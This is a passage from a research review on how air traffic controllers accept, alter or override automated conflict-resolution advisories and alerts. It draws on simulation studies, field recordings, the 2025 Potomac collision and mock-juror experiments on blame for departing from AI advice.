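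To measure consistency, the researchers had each controller solve a right-angle crossing, much like that of A and B, four times among other scenarios. Seven controllers always sent the aircraft they moved first behind the other, and four always sent it in front. But only three turned the same aircraft to the right every time. Westin later found the same pattern in the manual solutions from all of his experiments. Controllers were consistent about the outline of a solution, such as whether to pass in front or behind, but not about the direction or size of the turn.

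This could explain many of the rejections at Shannon, where the team matched solutions by aircraft, type of instruction and direction. A controller who always passes one aircraft behind the other may turn aircraft A on one occasion and B on another. A replay of either solution accurately copies what the controller did, but it may not be what the same controller wants that day.

The test of whether controllers distrust machines was too small to be conclusive. The five experienced controllers received proposals that the researchers attributed either to another controller or to automation. They rejected only one of 20, and some admitted accepting proposals they disagreed with. In questionnaires, which yielded full data from only four of them, they rated the supposedly human proposals as slightly safer and more like their own, although the proposals were the same. These controllers may have had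 a mild bias against automation, but it did not show in which proposals they accepted.

The nine trainees used two versions of a diagram around the selected aircraft. One showed which headings would cause a conflict at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed this for all its possible speeds. The trainees found the second version more cluttered but easier to understand. They accepted 72 per cent of proposals with each version. They accepted 78 per cent of proposals in their own style and 67 per cent of those in a colleague's, a gap of two proposals out of 18. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), a separate paper on these trainees, reports that the effect of style was not statistically significant.

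### Personalised advice with explanations

The European MAHALO project ran a larger test with machine-learning software. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom supplied usable data. Those in Italy averaged 21 years of experience and those in Sweden 16.5, far more than the Shannon group.

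Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers received three kinds of advice:

- Personal advice followed the individual controller's usual solution.
- Group advice came from a model trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- Optimised advice came from a model that ignored controllers' habits and tried to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour.

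The researchers had planned to train a separate model for each controller, but 36 conflicts provided too little data, so they based the personal advice on patterns they found in each controller's solutions. Controllers could accept the advice, alter the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its height instead. Those in Sweden could also reject the advice outright.

Personalisation did not have a consistent effect on how far controllers agreed with the advice.

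| Site and crossing angle | Advice that controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised, compared with personal and group |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised, compared with group |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group, compared with optimised |

The separation the advice would leave between the aircraft probably explains much of this. In Italy, the optimised advice had a target of 6.6 or 7.7 miles and appeared early in the scenario, while in Sweden it had a target of more than 10 miles and appeared later. At the 68-degree crossing in Italy, controllers changed the planned distance by an average of 0.5 miles when the advice was optimised, but by 1.6 miles when it was meant to match their own style. Some of them also rated the optimised advice as closer to what they would have done. The personal advice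 may therefore have matched what these controllers had done by hand, but not what they wanted from a tool.

Westin and colleagues also varied how much explanation the display gave. The simplest version showed only a line for the proposed heading. The next added a diagram of headings that would cause a conflict, and the fullest also gave a written explanation that included the software's target distance.

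Explanation had no significant overall effect on acceptance, and the slight trend was towards lower acceptance, not the increase the team had expected. At the 134-degree crossing in Italy, more explanation raised agreement with the group advice but lowered agreement with the personal and optimised advice.

Responses to the optimised advice suggest why. The researchers divided the controllers by how close their usual margin was to the one the software aimed for. In Italy, with the fullest explanation at the 134-degree crossing, the typical controller in the closer group left the planned distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.6 miles. In Sweden the figures were 1.1 and 3.2 miles. The explanation seems to have made it easier for controllers to notice that the software's target margin differed from their own. Each group had only seven to nine members,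 and the team made many comparisons, so the finding is tentative.

Explanation therefore did more than make controllers more willing to accept advice, but the study does not show that it helped them tell good advice from bad, because it describes no condition in which the advice was unsafe. A message that the software's target separation between A and B is 6.8 miles helps a controller who wants 8, but it would not reveal that the software had not accounted for a third aircraft.

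### Automated resolutions in the FAA and NASA simulations

Controllers override some proposals because the software lacks a rule that they follow. Such a proposal can separate two aircraft but still be unsuitable for managing the sector. In the United States, westbound flights normally cruise at even-numbered levels and eastbound flights at odd-numbered ones, to help keep opposing traffic apart. Hah and colleagues found that the software in their FAA simulation did not apply this rule and sometimes ranked a wrong-way level as the best solution. The controllers chose another level instead, which in one recorded case took about 20 extra seconds. A descent of 1,000 feet would also put A, flying east at 35,000 feet, at a wrong-way level. A controller might accept that for a few minutes but not for the rest of the flight.

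The 12 controllers in that simulation differed greatly in how often they opened the advisory menus, from 5 to 63 times in a 50-minute run at the radar position. Fewer conflict alerts occurred when advisories were available, which suggests that the controllers resolved conflicts earlier. Some found the tool less useful when they were very busy, although heavy traffic had made the Shannon controllers accept more proposals. Effort may explain the difference, since a Shannon controller could answer a proposal with a single click, whereas most participants thought the FAA's tool had too many steps and too much information.

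In a 2012 NASA simulation, controllers could request a solution to a conflict and indicate which aircraft they would rather move and whether they preferred a change of height or route. Homola, Morey and colleagues analysed the condition with traffic about 50 per cent above normal in *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*. The five radar controllers used the tool for 22 per cent of the conflicts on their displays. It produced 258 solutions, and the controllers did not implement 54 per cent of them.

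These controllers rated their confidence in the software highly despite leaving many of its solutions unused, so counting each unused solution as an override would understate their trust in it. A controller who requests a solution may only want to see what is possible. Whether controllers used a solution also appeared to depend on practical matters, such as whether the aircraft could receive instructions by datalink, which controller was responsible for it and where it would lose separation.

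In the most automated condition of the same simulation, the software resolved some conflicts by itself. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues compared its resolutions with the controllers' in *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*. The software rarely changed an aircraft's altitude, while the controllers did so in about a quarter or more of the common types of conflict. Controllers often stop a climbing aircraft below crossing traffic and let it continue afterwards, but the software could not easily send such an instruction by datalink. Mercer and colleagues think this mismatch could disrupt cooperation between controllers and software.

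The controllers' habits also changed with their equipment. When they had to speak every instruction, they resolved 83 per cent of conflicts by changing height. That dropped to 61 per cent in a condition with heavier traffic, where they could send route changes to half of the aircraft by datalink. Route changes take longer to speak, so the controllers may have preferred height changes partly to save time. A tool trained to copy controllers who spoke every instruction would soon have been out of date.

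### How many overrides are justified

For this calculation, an override is justified if the advisory was unsound. Suppose the software issues 1,000 advisories, 900 sound and 100 unsound. Controllers reject 10 per cent of the sound ones (90) and 60 per cent of the unsound ones (60). Of their 150 overrides, 60 are justified, or 40 per cent.

Even this overstates how often the controller saw the problem. If controllers reject 10 per cent of all advisories, good or bad, as a matter of taste, then taste explains about 10 of the 60 justified overrides. Only the other 50, a third of all overrides, depended on telling bad advice from good.

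The share of justified overrides also depends heavily on how good the software is. In every row of the next table, controllers reject 10 per cent of sound advisories and 60 per cent of unsound ones.

| Advisories that are sound | Sound ones rejected | Unsound ones rejected | Overrides that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 120 | 60% |
| 90% | 90 | 60 | 40% |
| 95% | 95 | 30 | 24% |
| 99% | 99 | 6 | 6% |

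When the software's accuracy rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the share of overrides that are justified drops from 40 to 6 per cent, even though the controllers judge correct and incorrect advisories exactly as well as before. An employer who saw only this drop might wrongly conclude that the controllers had become careless.

The experiments give only rough values for the rejection rates. If controllers rejected 25 per cent of sound advisories, as those at Shannon did when the advisories were their own solutions, and the software was sound 90 per cent of the time, 21 per cent of overrides would be justified. Strickland's students, who judged only whether a conflict existed, rejected 6 per cent of correct labels and 73 per cent of wrong ones. At those rates, about 57 per cent of overrides would be justified.

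Overriding can be safe even when few overrides are justified, because an unjustified override often replaces one workable solution with another. Suppose that following an unsound advisory leads to a loss of separation half the time, following a sound one never does, and a controller's own manoeuvre does one time in 100. With software that is sound 90 per cent of the time, the 150 overrides lead to 1.5 losses on average, whereas following the advice in those cases would have led to 30. At 99 per cent, overriding leads to about one loss, compared with three from following the advice. Following the advice is safer only when the software is almost perfect. If one advisory in 1,000 is unsound, about 100 overrides lead to one loss, while following the advice would have led to 0.3.

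An investigator usually sees only the overrides that ended badly, and the justified share may be higher among these than among all overrides, because traffic that the software handles badly may also be difficult for the controller. Suppose the controller's own manoeuvre fails 3 per cent of the time when the advisory is unsound and 1 per cent of the time when it is sound. The 60 justified overrides would then lead to 1.8 losses and the 90 unjustified ones to 0.9. Two thirds of the losses would follow justified overrides, even though only 40 per cent of all overrides were justified.

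### Designing tools around disagreement

A tool that copies the controller's style should produce fewer overrides, but Westin warns that personalised systems can increase acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. Suppose personalisation halves both rejection rates in the example with 900 sound advisories, to 5 per cent of sound advisories and 30 per cent of unsound ones. The number of overrides drops from 150 to 75, and the justified share stays at 40 per cent. This might look like an improvement even though controllers now follow 70 of the 100 unsound advisories, up from 40.

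Westin and colleagues propose that a new tool's advice should closely match controllers' own solutions, then gradually move towards better ones as trust grows. This might overcome a controller's reluctance to try a useful tool. However, controllers could also get used to accepting the advice without checking it, just as it becomes less familiar. The experiments by Westin and colleagues did not test such a change over time.

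Showing reasons is more likely to help if they let the controller check for errors. A display could list the aircraft that the software checked and the level it expects each to reach. A controller who knows that one of them has permission to climb higher could then see why a proposed descent is wrong. Westin and colleagues suggest that software should also explain why its solution is better than the one the controller prefers. To test either kind of explanation, researchers would have to mix sound and unsound advisories and measure how often controllers reject each kind. If an explanation reduced rejections of both, it would have made controllers more compliant without improving their judgement of the advisories.

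Offering several solutions could prevent some overrides that are only a matter of taste. If a controller can choose between the 5-degree turn and the 30-knot reduction for A, choosing the second is no longer an override. Suppose this halved the rejection of sound advisories from 10 to 5 per cent and left the rejection of unsound ones at 60 per cent. The justified share of overrides would rise from 40 to 57 per cent, so an investigator could learn more from each remaining override. But the complaints in the FAA simulation suggest that a list may take too long to use when traffic is heavy. An adjustable margin might take less time, and Westin and colleagues consider it the most promising setting to let controllers change.

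The record should distinguish altered advisories from rejected ones. A controller who widens aircraft A's turn from 5 degrees to 8 has largely accepted the software's plan, but one who tells A to descend instead has rejected it.

Controllers may not reliably report the reasons for their decisions. In the Swedish study of the right-angle crossing, seven controllers consistently sent the same aircraft behind the other. When the researchers later asked how they preferred to solve that conflict, none of the 14 controllers described that solution, and four described the reverse. A controller could therefore give an honest account of an override that differs from what guided the decision. The MAHALO researchers asked controllers after each response how far they agreed with the advice and understood it, but not why they had changed it. Asking why at that point, and comparing the answers with the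 recorded traffic, would show how far an investigator could rely on such explanations.

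## How controllers treat alerts in real operations

Controllers receive far more alerts than advisories, and most of the alerts need no action. If a controller doesn't act on an alert and the two aircraft then lose separation, the controller may say that the last hundred alerts like it needed no action. This is a better excuse if the controller looked at the two aircraft and saw no need to act, because ICAO and the FAA require that assessment, and the software's past errors don't remove the requirement.

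### Why rare conflicts produce many needless alerts

Suppose software examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are in real conflict. It catches 99 per cent of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe pairs. That gives 9.9 correct alerts and, from the 9,990 safe pairs, 99.9 wrong ones. Only 9 per cent of the roughly 110 alerts are real.

In general, let b be the share of pairs in conflict, h the share of conflicts that the software catches, and f the share of safe pairs that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are real is then

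hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

| Real conflicts in 10,000 pairs | Conflicts caught | Safe pairs wrongly flagged | Alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 198 | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1% | 20 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 19 | 47% |

The first two rows describe the same software, which looks much better in the second only because conflicts are ten times as common there. The last row shows what might happen if the designers made the software require more evidence before raising an alert. Most of the needless alerts disappear, but the software misses one conflict in ten instead of one in 100.

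Designers usually accept needless alerts because a missed conflict can end in a collision. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, describe a similar trade-off in timing. Software that looks further ahead gives fewer late alerts but more premature ones, for instance when one aircraft is 12 seconds from a planned turn.

An alert that is real 9 per cent of the time is still worth checking, because it raises the chance that a given pair is in conflict 90-fold, from 0.1 per cent. If the controller needs three seconds to look at each flagged pair, checking all 110 takes five and a half minutes and finds nearly all the conflicts. Since most of the alerts are false, the controller has good reason to check the pair before turning an aircraft.

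The odds can be much worse than 9 per cent. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from high-altitude airspace in West Africa over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. A controller who dismissed every alert without looking at it would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time, but would have missed the two that were not false. The full paper warns that controllers may start to disregard alerts if false ones are frequent and sound the same as other alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. This effect is plausible, but a high rate of false alerts does not prove that it occurs.

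### What American controllers did about 607 alerts

Allendoerfer and colleagues studied alerts for the FAA after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, in which controllers seemed not to have noticed or properly responded to an alert. They collected about a week of data from 22 facilities, with 36,705 conflict alerts, and selected alerts mainly from the busiest sectors and hours for alerts. For each alert they selected, they listened to radio and telephone recordings from five minutes before it to five minutes after, and counted any message that addressed the conflict as a response.

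| | En route | Near airports |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts with usable recordings | 231 | 376 |
| Alerts that drew a response | 38% | 56% |
| Alerts that drew no response | 62% | 44% |
| Highest estimate of needless alerts | 87% | 81% |

Controllers appeared to ignore about half of the alerts, but many of the aircraft involved were on military, training or helicopter flights whose paths the controllers had agreed beforehand. In en-route airspace, these flights made up 52 per cent of the aircraft involved. Many other alerts were brief. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that a controller and pilot need at least 20 seconds to respond, but 31 per cent of en-route alerts lasted 12 seconds or less.

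When controllers responded, 67 per cent of the aircraft had received the response before the alert appeared. A controller who is already handling a conflict can therefore seem to ignore the alert. Suppose the controller tells aircraft A to descend ten seconds before the conflict alert for A and B. The pilot has read the instruction back, but A has not yet left its level, and en-route radar updates its position only every 12 seconds. The alert sounds, the controller says nothing more, and the alert stops once the software detects the descent. An investigator who started the recording at the alert would hear no response.

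The highest estimates of needless alerts seem to count these cases too. In en-route airspace, 62 per cent of alerts drew no response, and adding two thirds of the alerts that did draw one gives the estimate of 87 per cent. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, a conference paper by the same team (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), gives the narrower estimates of 62 and 44 per cent. The narrower estimates are safer to use, because an alert that follows an instruction can still be useful. The controller may learn from it that the turn was too small or that the pilot hasn't started it.

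Some controllers waited a long time after the alert before acting. When the controller's first action about an aircraft was to give an instruction, the median delay was 88 seconds, though there were only 23 such cases. For A and B, the same delay would leave only ten of the 98 seconds between the conflict alert and the loss of separation, which is too little time for a climb. The controllers who waited had presumably judged their conflicts to be less urgent, and the results are consistent with that judgement.

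None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the team's wider sample led to a recorded operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft properly separated. This is reassuring about ordinary practice, but it does not rule out rare failures. Even if those alerts had been a random sample, the true rate could have been about one error in 500 alerts, or about 70 errors among the 36,705.

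### The search for a cry-wolf effect

Allendoerfer and colleagues concluded that needless alerts were the most serious human problem with the alerting systems, and urged the FAA to make reducing them a top priority. They had measured how common these alerts were, but not whether the alerts made controllers respond worse. They relied for that on research from other settings, such as hospitals, where staff no longer responded to every alarm because there were so many.

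Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined whether needless alerts dull controllers' responses. They used radar tracks to classify 495 en-route conflict alerts as true or false and to see whether and when an aircraft changed course or height. They classed 45 per cent of the alerts as false, including many nuisance alerts, and the rate varied between centres from 28 to 58 per cent. If needless alerts have this effect, the centres with more of them should have missed more true alerts or responded to them later.

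The centres with more false alerts had more alerts that controllers did not respond to. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers there failed to respond to true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers often moved an aircraft before the alert appeared. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), analysed 497 alerts from five facilities and found that a higher false alert rate was not associated with more losses of separation.

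A higher share of false alerts can increase the number left unanswered, even if controllers' response rates to true and false alerts stay the same. Suppose controllers at two centres respond to 90 per cent of true alerts and 20 per cent of false ones. Each centre has 100 alerts, of which 30 are false at the first centre and 60 at the second. Controllers leave 31 alerts unanswered at the first centre (7 true and 24 false) and 52 at the second (4 true and 48 false). A manager who saw only the totals might conclude that the second group had stopped paying attention to alerts, although both groups respond to true alerts at the same rate.

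Needless alerts might do less harm in air traffic control than in a hospital. The evidence a controller needs to check an alert is on the same display, so checking may take only a glance. Controllers also watch the traffic continuously and often already know about the pair of aircraft. If they find most conflicts themselves, their performance depends less on how much they trust the alerts.

This result comes from only five facilities, though. With five data points, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant on the usual test, so the comparison could have missed a moderate cry-wolf effect. Every centre also had a false alert rate of at least 28 per cent, so the comparison would not reveal whether controllers already become less responsive at lower rates.

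Wickens and colleagues did find, worryingly, that controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less when the geometry of a conflict was hard to picture. In alarm research, reliance usually means assuming all is well when there is no alert, and compliance means acting when there is one. So controllers seem to have responded less readily to alerts when they were less able to judge the conflict themselves.

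The two teams drew different conclusions from what may be largely the same recordings. Allendoerfer and colleagues report that the FAA funded researchers at two institutions, including Wickens's, to analyse conflict alerts from the Allendoerfer project. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for major changes to the alert software, except perhaps to help with conflicts that are hard to picture. Their finding is more relevant to blame because they tested how controllers treated true alerts, and it does not support the claim that frequent false alerts had made controllers unable to respond to real ones. A controller using that excuse would need evidence about the unit and type of alert involved.

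### How British controllers learn which warnings to check

In *Trustworthy AI*, Rob Procter and Mark Rouncefield (2025) examine how controllers decide when to trust a tool. They watched controllers at work in two British operations rooms and also draw on discussions with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed were never conflicts, and that controllers had to get "good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another thought a tool was "spot on" 90 per cent of the time, but took more care in certain situations after being caught out in them.

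The controllers seem to have been describing conflict detection tools that look several minutes ahead, rather than the alert that sounds in the last two minutes before a predicted conflict. With these tools, a controller who wants to climb an aircraft can compare the warning with the radar, the cleared levels and the route, and has time to change the plan. Applying the same habits to an alert that leaves less than two minutes would be risky.

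In *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) call controllers' knowledge of where a tool is strong or weak its "trust contours". According to the paper, controllers base this knowledge on how the tool works and on unusual cases they remember in which they or a colleague found it wrong. When in doubt, they compare its output with that of other tools. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone for a decision.

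On this account, discounting some warnings is part of a competent controller's skill. After a loss of separation, an investigator can check whether the controller's doubt about a warning was reasonable by asking colleagues about the tool. It was reasonable if they describe the same weakness and the warning fitted that description. The investigator should ask colleagues on the same watch, the group that works its shifts together, because the controllers told Procter and Rouncefield that different watches interpret information and use their equipment in different ways.

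Controllers can also learn the wrong lesson from shared experience. Suppose 99 of every 100 warnings of some type are needless. A controller who dismisses them all unread gets the same result 99 times out of 100 as one who checks each one, and may grow more confident every time. Both could sincerely say they know the tool's weaknesses. Procter and Rouncefield recorded how controllers explain their judgement, but not how often it was wrong. NATS, the British air traffic provider, is a partner in the project that funded the work.

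### Switching alerts off

Some units have dealt with needless alerts by switching off the alert or its sound. IFATCA's *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025) collects examples that its member associations reported in 2023. One European approach unit turned off its short-term conflict alert because technicians could not adjust it to the unit's different separation minima. A South American provider used the sound of a ringing telephone for every kind of safety alert. It silenced the sound because it rang all day, but left the visual alerts on.

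Some providers treat the loss of an alert more seriously. At one European unit, controllers slow the flow of traffic when engineers turn the conflict alert off. In two countries in the Americas, controllers can dismiss an early warning once they are dealing with the conflict, but they cannot suppress a second alert that appears if a loss of separation becomes imminent.

IFATCA thinks part of the trouble is that providers use a last defence against collision as an everyday tool for keeping aircraft separated. An alert set to catch every possible loss of separation will sound in many situations where a collision is unlikely. The federation's committees proposed that nobody be able to switch such systems off on impulse, and that providers review the settings regularly with controllers' help. Controllers could briefly silence the sound but not remove the visual alert.

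These proposals rest partly on the claim that needless alerts make controllers respond worse. IFATCA takes this from Friedman-Berg and colleagues and does not mention the contrary result from Wickens and colleagues. The case for better settings doesn't depend on that claim, since needless alerts waste attention anyway. In one exchange that Allendoerfer and colleagues transcribed, a controller had to pass on a low-altitude warning but told the pilot that it "starts going bananas" on a normal approach because someone had set the wrong heights.

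Controllers may leave such alerts on because they fear blame. Allendoerfer and colleagues report that controllers and supervisors worried about being blamed if they suppressed an alert and an error followed. A controller who leaves a useless alert flashing takes no personal risk, even if it distracts everyone nearby. This resembles the accountability asymmetry for advisories, where controllers also risk blame by departing from the software's default. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend a snooze function instead, which would bring the alert back if the conflict lasted too long or became more urgent.

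IFATCA's paper also proposes a change to the federation's policy on liability. The existing policy on the short-term conflict alert (STCA) rejected the idea that having one must increase a controller's legal liability, "unless STCA provides a definitive course of action". The exception implies that software that specifies what the controller should do might increase liability. The proposed replacement drops the exception and says that a controller's liability shall not increase when any such tool is fitted. That would cover a tool that issues advisories, so the replacement comes closer than the policies described earlier to protecting a controller who overrides one. Like those policies, it would be the federation's position and not law.

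### Washington, 29 January 2025

In some accidents, an alert points to a real danger and the response is still inadequate. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) titled its final report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*.

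One controller in the tower was handling both the airport's local traffic and the helicopters, according to the analysis that the NTSB (2026) sent to Congress. About five minutes before the collision, the jet's crew called the tower on their way to runway 1, and the controller asked whether they could take runway 33 instead. The jet had just turned towards runway 33 when the helicopter, flying south along the river, collided with it.

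The Washington Times (2026) reported that the controller had told his supervisor about ten minutes earlier that he felt "a little overwhelmed", but the supervisor did nothing to reduce his workload. In the last 90 seconds, the controller was managing 12 aircraft, five of them helicopters.

When the weather allowed, the tower's controllers kept helicopters and aeroplanes apart mainly by visual separation, in which a pilot who can see the other aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. The NTSB (2026) reported in its board meeting slides that this kept controllers' workload down, and that controllers at the tower had a history of misunderstanding and misapplying the method. The controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet once, but did not update them as the two aircraft converged.

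The conflict alert first appeared 26 seconds before the collision, with the aircraft 1.6 miles apart. The controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight (Flying, *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision*, 2026) but never warned the jet's crew. The jet's crew could not hear the helicopter's replies because the two aircraft were on different frequencies, according to another set of NTSB slides (2026).

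Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that a controller and pilot need at least 20 seconds to respond to an alert, which left about six of those 26 seconds to spare. Asking one crew a question, waiting for the answer and then giving an instruction would probably have used up that time. An immediate order to turn or climb might have worked, but the controller would have had to recognise at once that the pilots were not going to avoid each other.

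The tower's routine use of visual separation made that harder. Allendoerfer and colleagues explain that alert software cannot tell when pilots are separating themselves by eye, so it produces needless alerts. A controller at such a tower would often see an alert for two aircraft whose pilots were already keeping safely apart. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board on controllers' performance, links recognising an impending collision to an "expectation driven process". A controller who expects the helicopter to avoid the jet may mistake converging tracks for the start of a normal crossing. Expectation, workload and experience of needless alerts could all have delayed a firmer response, and the timings alone cannot show how much each contributed.

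The board attributed the accident mainly to systemic failures rather than one controller's mistake. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) lists among the causes the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to an approach path and the air traffic system's over-reliance on visual separation. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the FAA and the Army failed in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. These findings about causes don't decide who is liable, but they support the view that an organisation shares responsibility for a misjudged alert if it has made needless alerts routine and left one person to sort them from real ones under a heavy load.

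### What operational records leave out

Accident files and routine recordings give opposite impressions of how risky it is to leave an alert unanswered, and neither measures that risk. In 2006 the NTSB asked the FAA to redesign its alerts after 11 accident investigations in which controllers had missed an alert or not acted properly on it. In the routine sample recorded by Allendoerfer and colleagues, every unanswered alert ended safely. At the rate they recorded, their 22 facilities would have produced more than seven million conflict alerts in four years.

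Field evidence on overrides is even scarcer, because all of these American studies concern alerts that propose no solution. As with alerts, a controller who rejects an advisory and keeps the aircraft apart normally has nothing to report. Suppose two centres each report four losses of separation after overrides in a year, but controllers overrode 100 advisories at the first and 2,000 at the second. Losses followed 4 per cent of overrides at the first centre and 0.2 per cent at the second, yet the incident reports would show four losses at each.

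An automatic log could supply the missing totals if it stored every advisory, the controller's next instruction to either aircraft and the smallest distance between them afterwards, whether or not anyone filed a report. Even then, an override that ended well might have been lucky rather than wise. Allendoerfer and colleagues had the same problem with alerts. They could not tell whether two aircraft would have lost separation if the controller had not moved one of them, and finding out would have meant studying each aircraft's path and flight plan.

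A log would not show what the controller had noticed. Controllers sitting side by side may settle a conflict by talking to each other, which the telephone recordings don't capture, and the radar data don't show whether a controller took a quick glance or none at all. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest tracking controllers' eyes in simulations and interviewing working controllers as soon as possible after an alert. They add that everyone involved would need to know that the interviews were completely separate from any formal investigation.

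## How blame is assigned and whether it changes decisions

Controllers are unlikely to speak freely in such interviews if they expect to be blamed for rejecting an advisory. IFATCA's legal committee assumed that they would be blamed, and the earlier cost model shows how this could lead a controller to choose a worse manoeuvre. That would happen only if people blame a controller more for overriding an advisory than for following it when the harm is the same, and if controllers change their decisions because they expect that blame.

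Researchers do not appear to have tested either claim on controllers. In the closest studies of blame, people judged imaginary doctors and drivers. The closest evidence on whether expecting blame changes decisions comes from students, pilots and bail judges.

### Doctors who reject a recommended dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which American adults read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The researchers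 analysed 1,356 responses after excluding about a third of participants, mostly for failing questions about the story. The results were similar without the exclusions.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not juries. A higher rating means less blame.

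| Who judged | Standard dose advised, accepted | Standard dose advised, rejected | Unusual dose advised, accepted | Unusual dose advised, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The doctors' 6.07 appears in print as 60.07, but the published confidence intervals imply the lower figure.)

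In 2020, doctors who went against the AI were rated 1.22 points lower than doctors who gave the same dose on its recommendation. Those who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not. For the unusual dose, which was five times the standard one, the ratings were 5.09 and 3.87. The gap between accepting and rejecting the standard recommendation was larger, at 1.90 points, because the doctor who rejected it also gave the unusual dose. The equivalent comparison for controllers would be between two people who both told aircraft A to descend and lost separation, one after the software proposed the descent and the other after it proposed a turn.

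The same calculation gives a penalty of only 0.42 points for the later American sample. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the 2020 pattern held, but the penalty was about two thirds smaller. Attitudes to AI may have changed, though the question was also worded differently. Among German adults, the penalty was 0.30 points for the standard dose and only 0.07 for the unusual one.

In the later samples, a doctor who refused the AI's unusual 4,500 mg dose and gave the standard one scored about the same as a doctor who accepted it, because the credit for ordinary treatment roughly cancelled the penalty for going against the AI. By analogy, a controller who refuses to send the eastbound aircraft A down to a level normally used by westbound traffic might attract little extra blame, while a controller who rejects an ordinary turn and tries something unorthodox could attract more.

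The German doctors are the nearest equivalent to the trained colleagues who would judge a controller. They were more lenient than the American public, and even their lowest average rating, 5.31, was on the favourable side of the scale, but they too gave lower ratings for rejecting the advice. For the same dose, rejecting the advice lowered the rating by 0.76 points if the dose was unusual and by 0.24 points if it was standard. The 0.24-point drop is small enough to be chance. Professional judges may therefore object mainly when someone departs from both the advice and normal practice. But the difference between the two drops could also be chance, and only about 60 doctors read each version, all from four academic hospitals.

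### Radiologists who miss what an AI flagged

A radiologist who dismisses an AI's flag on a scan is in much the same position as a controller who dismisses a conflict alert. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented such a case to 1,334 American adults (the figure is from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). Participants decided whether the radiologist, who had missed an abnormality, had breached the duty of care to the patient.

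Participants were more likely to find a radiologist at fault for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warned that this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed it without AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* adds that the radiologist's defence was neither better nor worse if the AI had missed the abnormality too. That suggests radiologists are blamed more for disagreeing with a correct AI, but get no less blame when they share its mistake.

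The penalty shrank when the researchers told participants how often the AI was wrong, though the effect was weaker for a missed cancer than for a missed brain bleed. One figure they gave was the false discovery rate, the share of the AI's positive findings that are false. The choice of figure could matter just as much after a loss of separation. In the earlier example of ten conflicts among 10,000 pairs of aircraft, the software caught 99 per cent of conflicts, but 91 per cent of its alerts were false. A disciplinary panel that heard only the first figure would be misled about how likely the dismissed alert was to be correct.

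Blame also depended on how the radiologist used the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study of March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75 per cent of jurors found a breach of duty in the first version and 53 per cent in the second, although the second radiologist had missed the bleed twice.

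The second radiologist had visibly made an independent judgement, which may have influenced the jurors, although the study did not examine their reasons. If controllers' colleagues react similarly, evidence that a controller checked the traffic could reduce blame even when the override failed. A tool that waits for the controller's own solution before showing an advisory would create such evidence, but would take more time.

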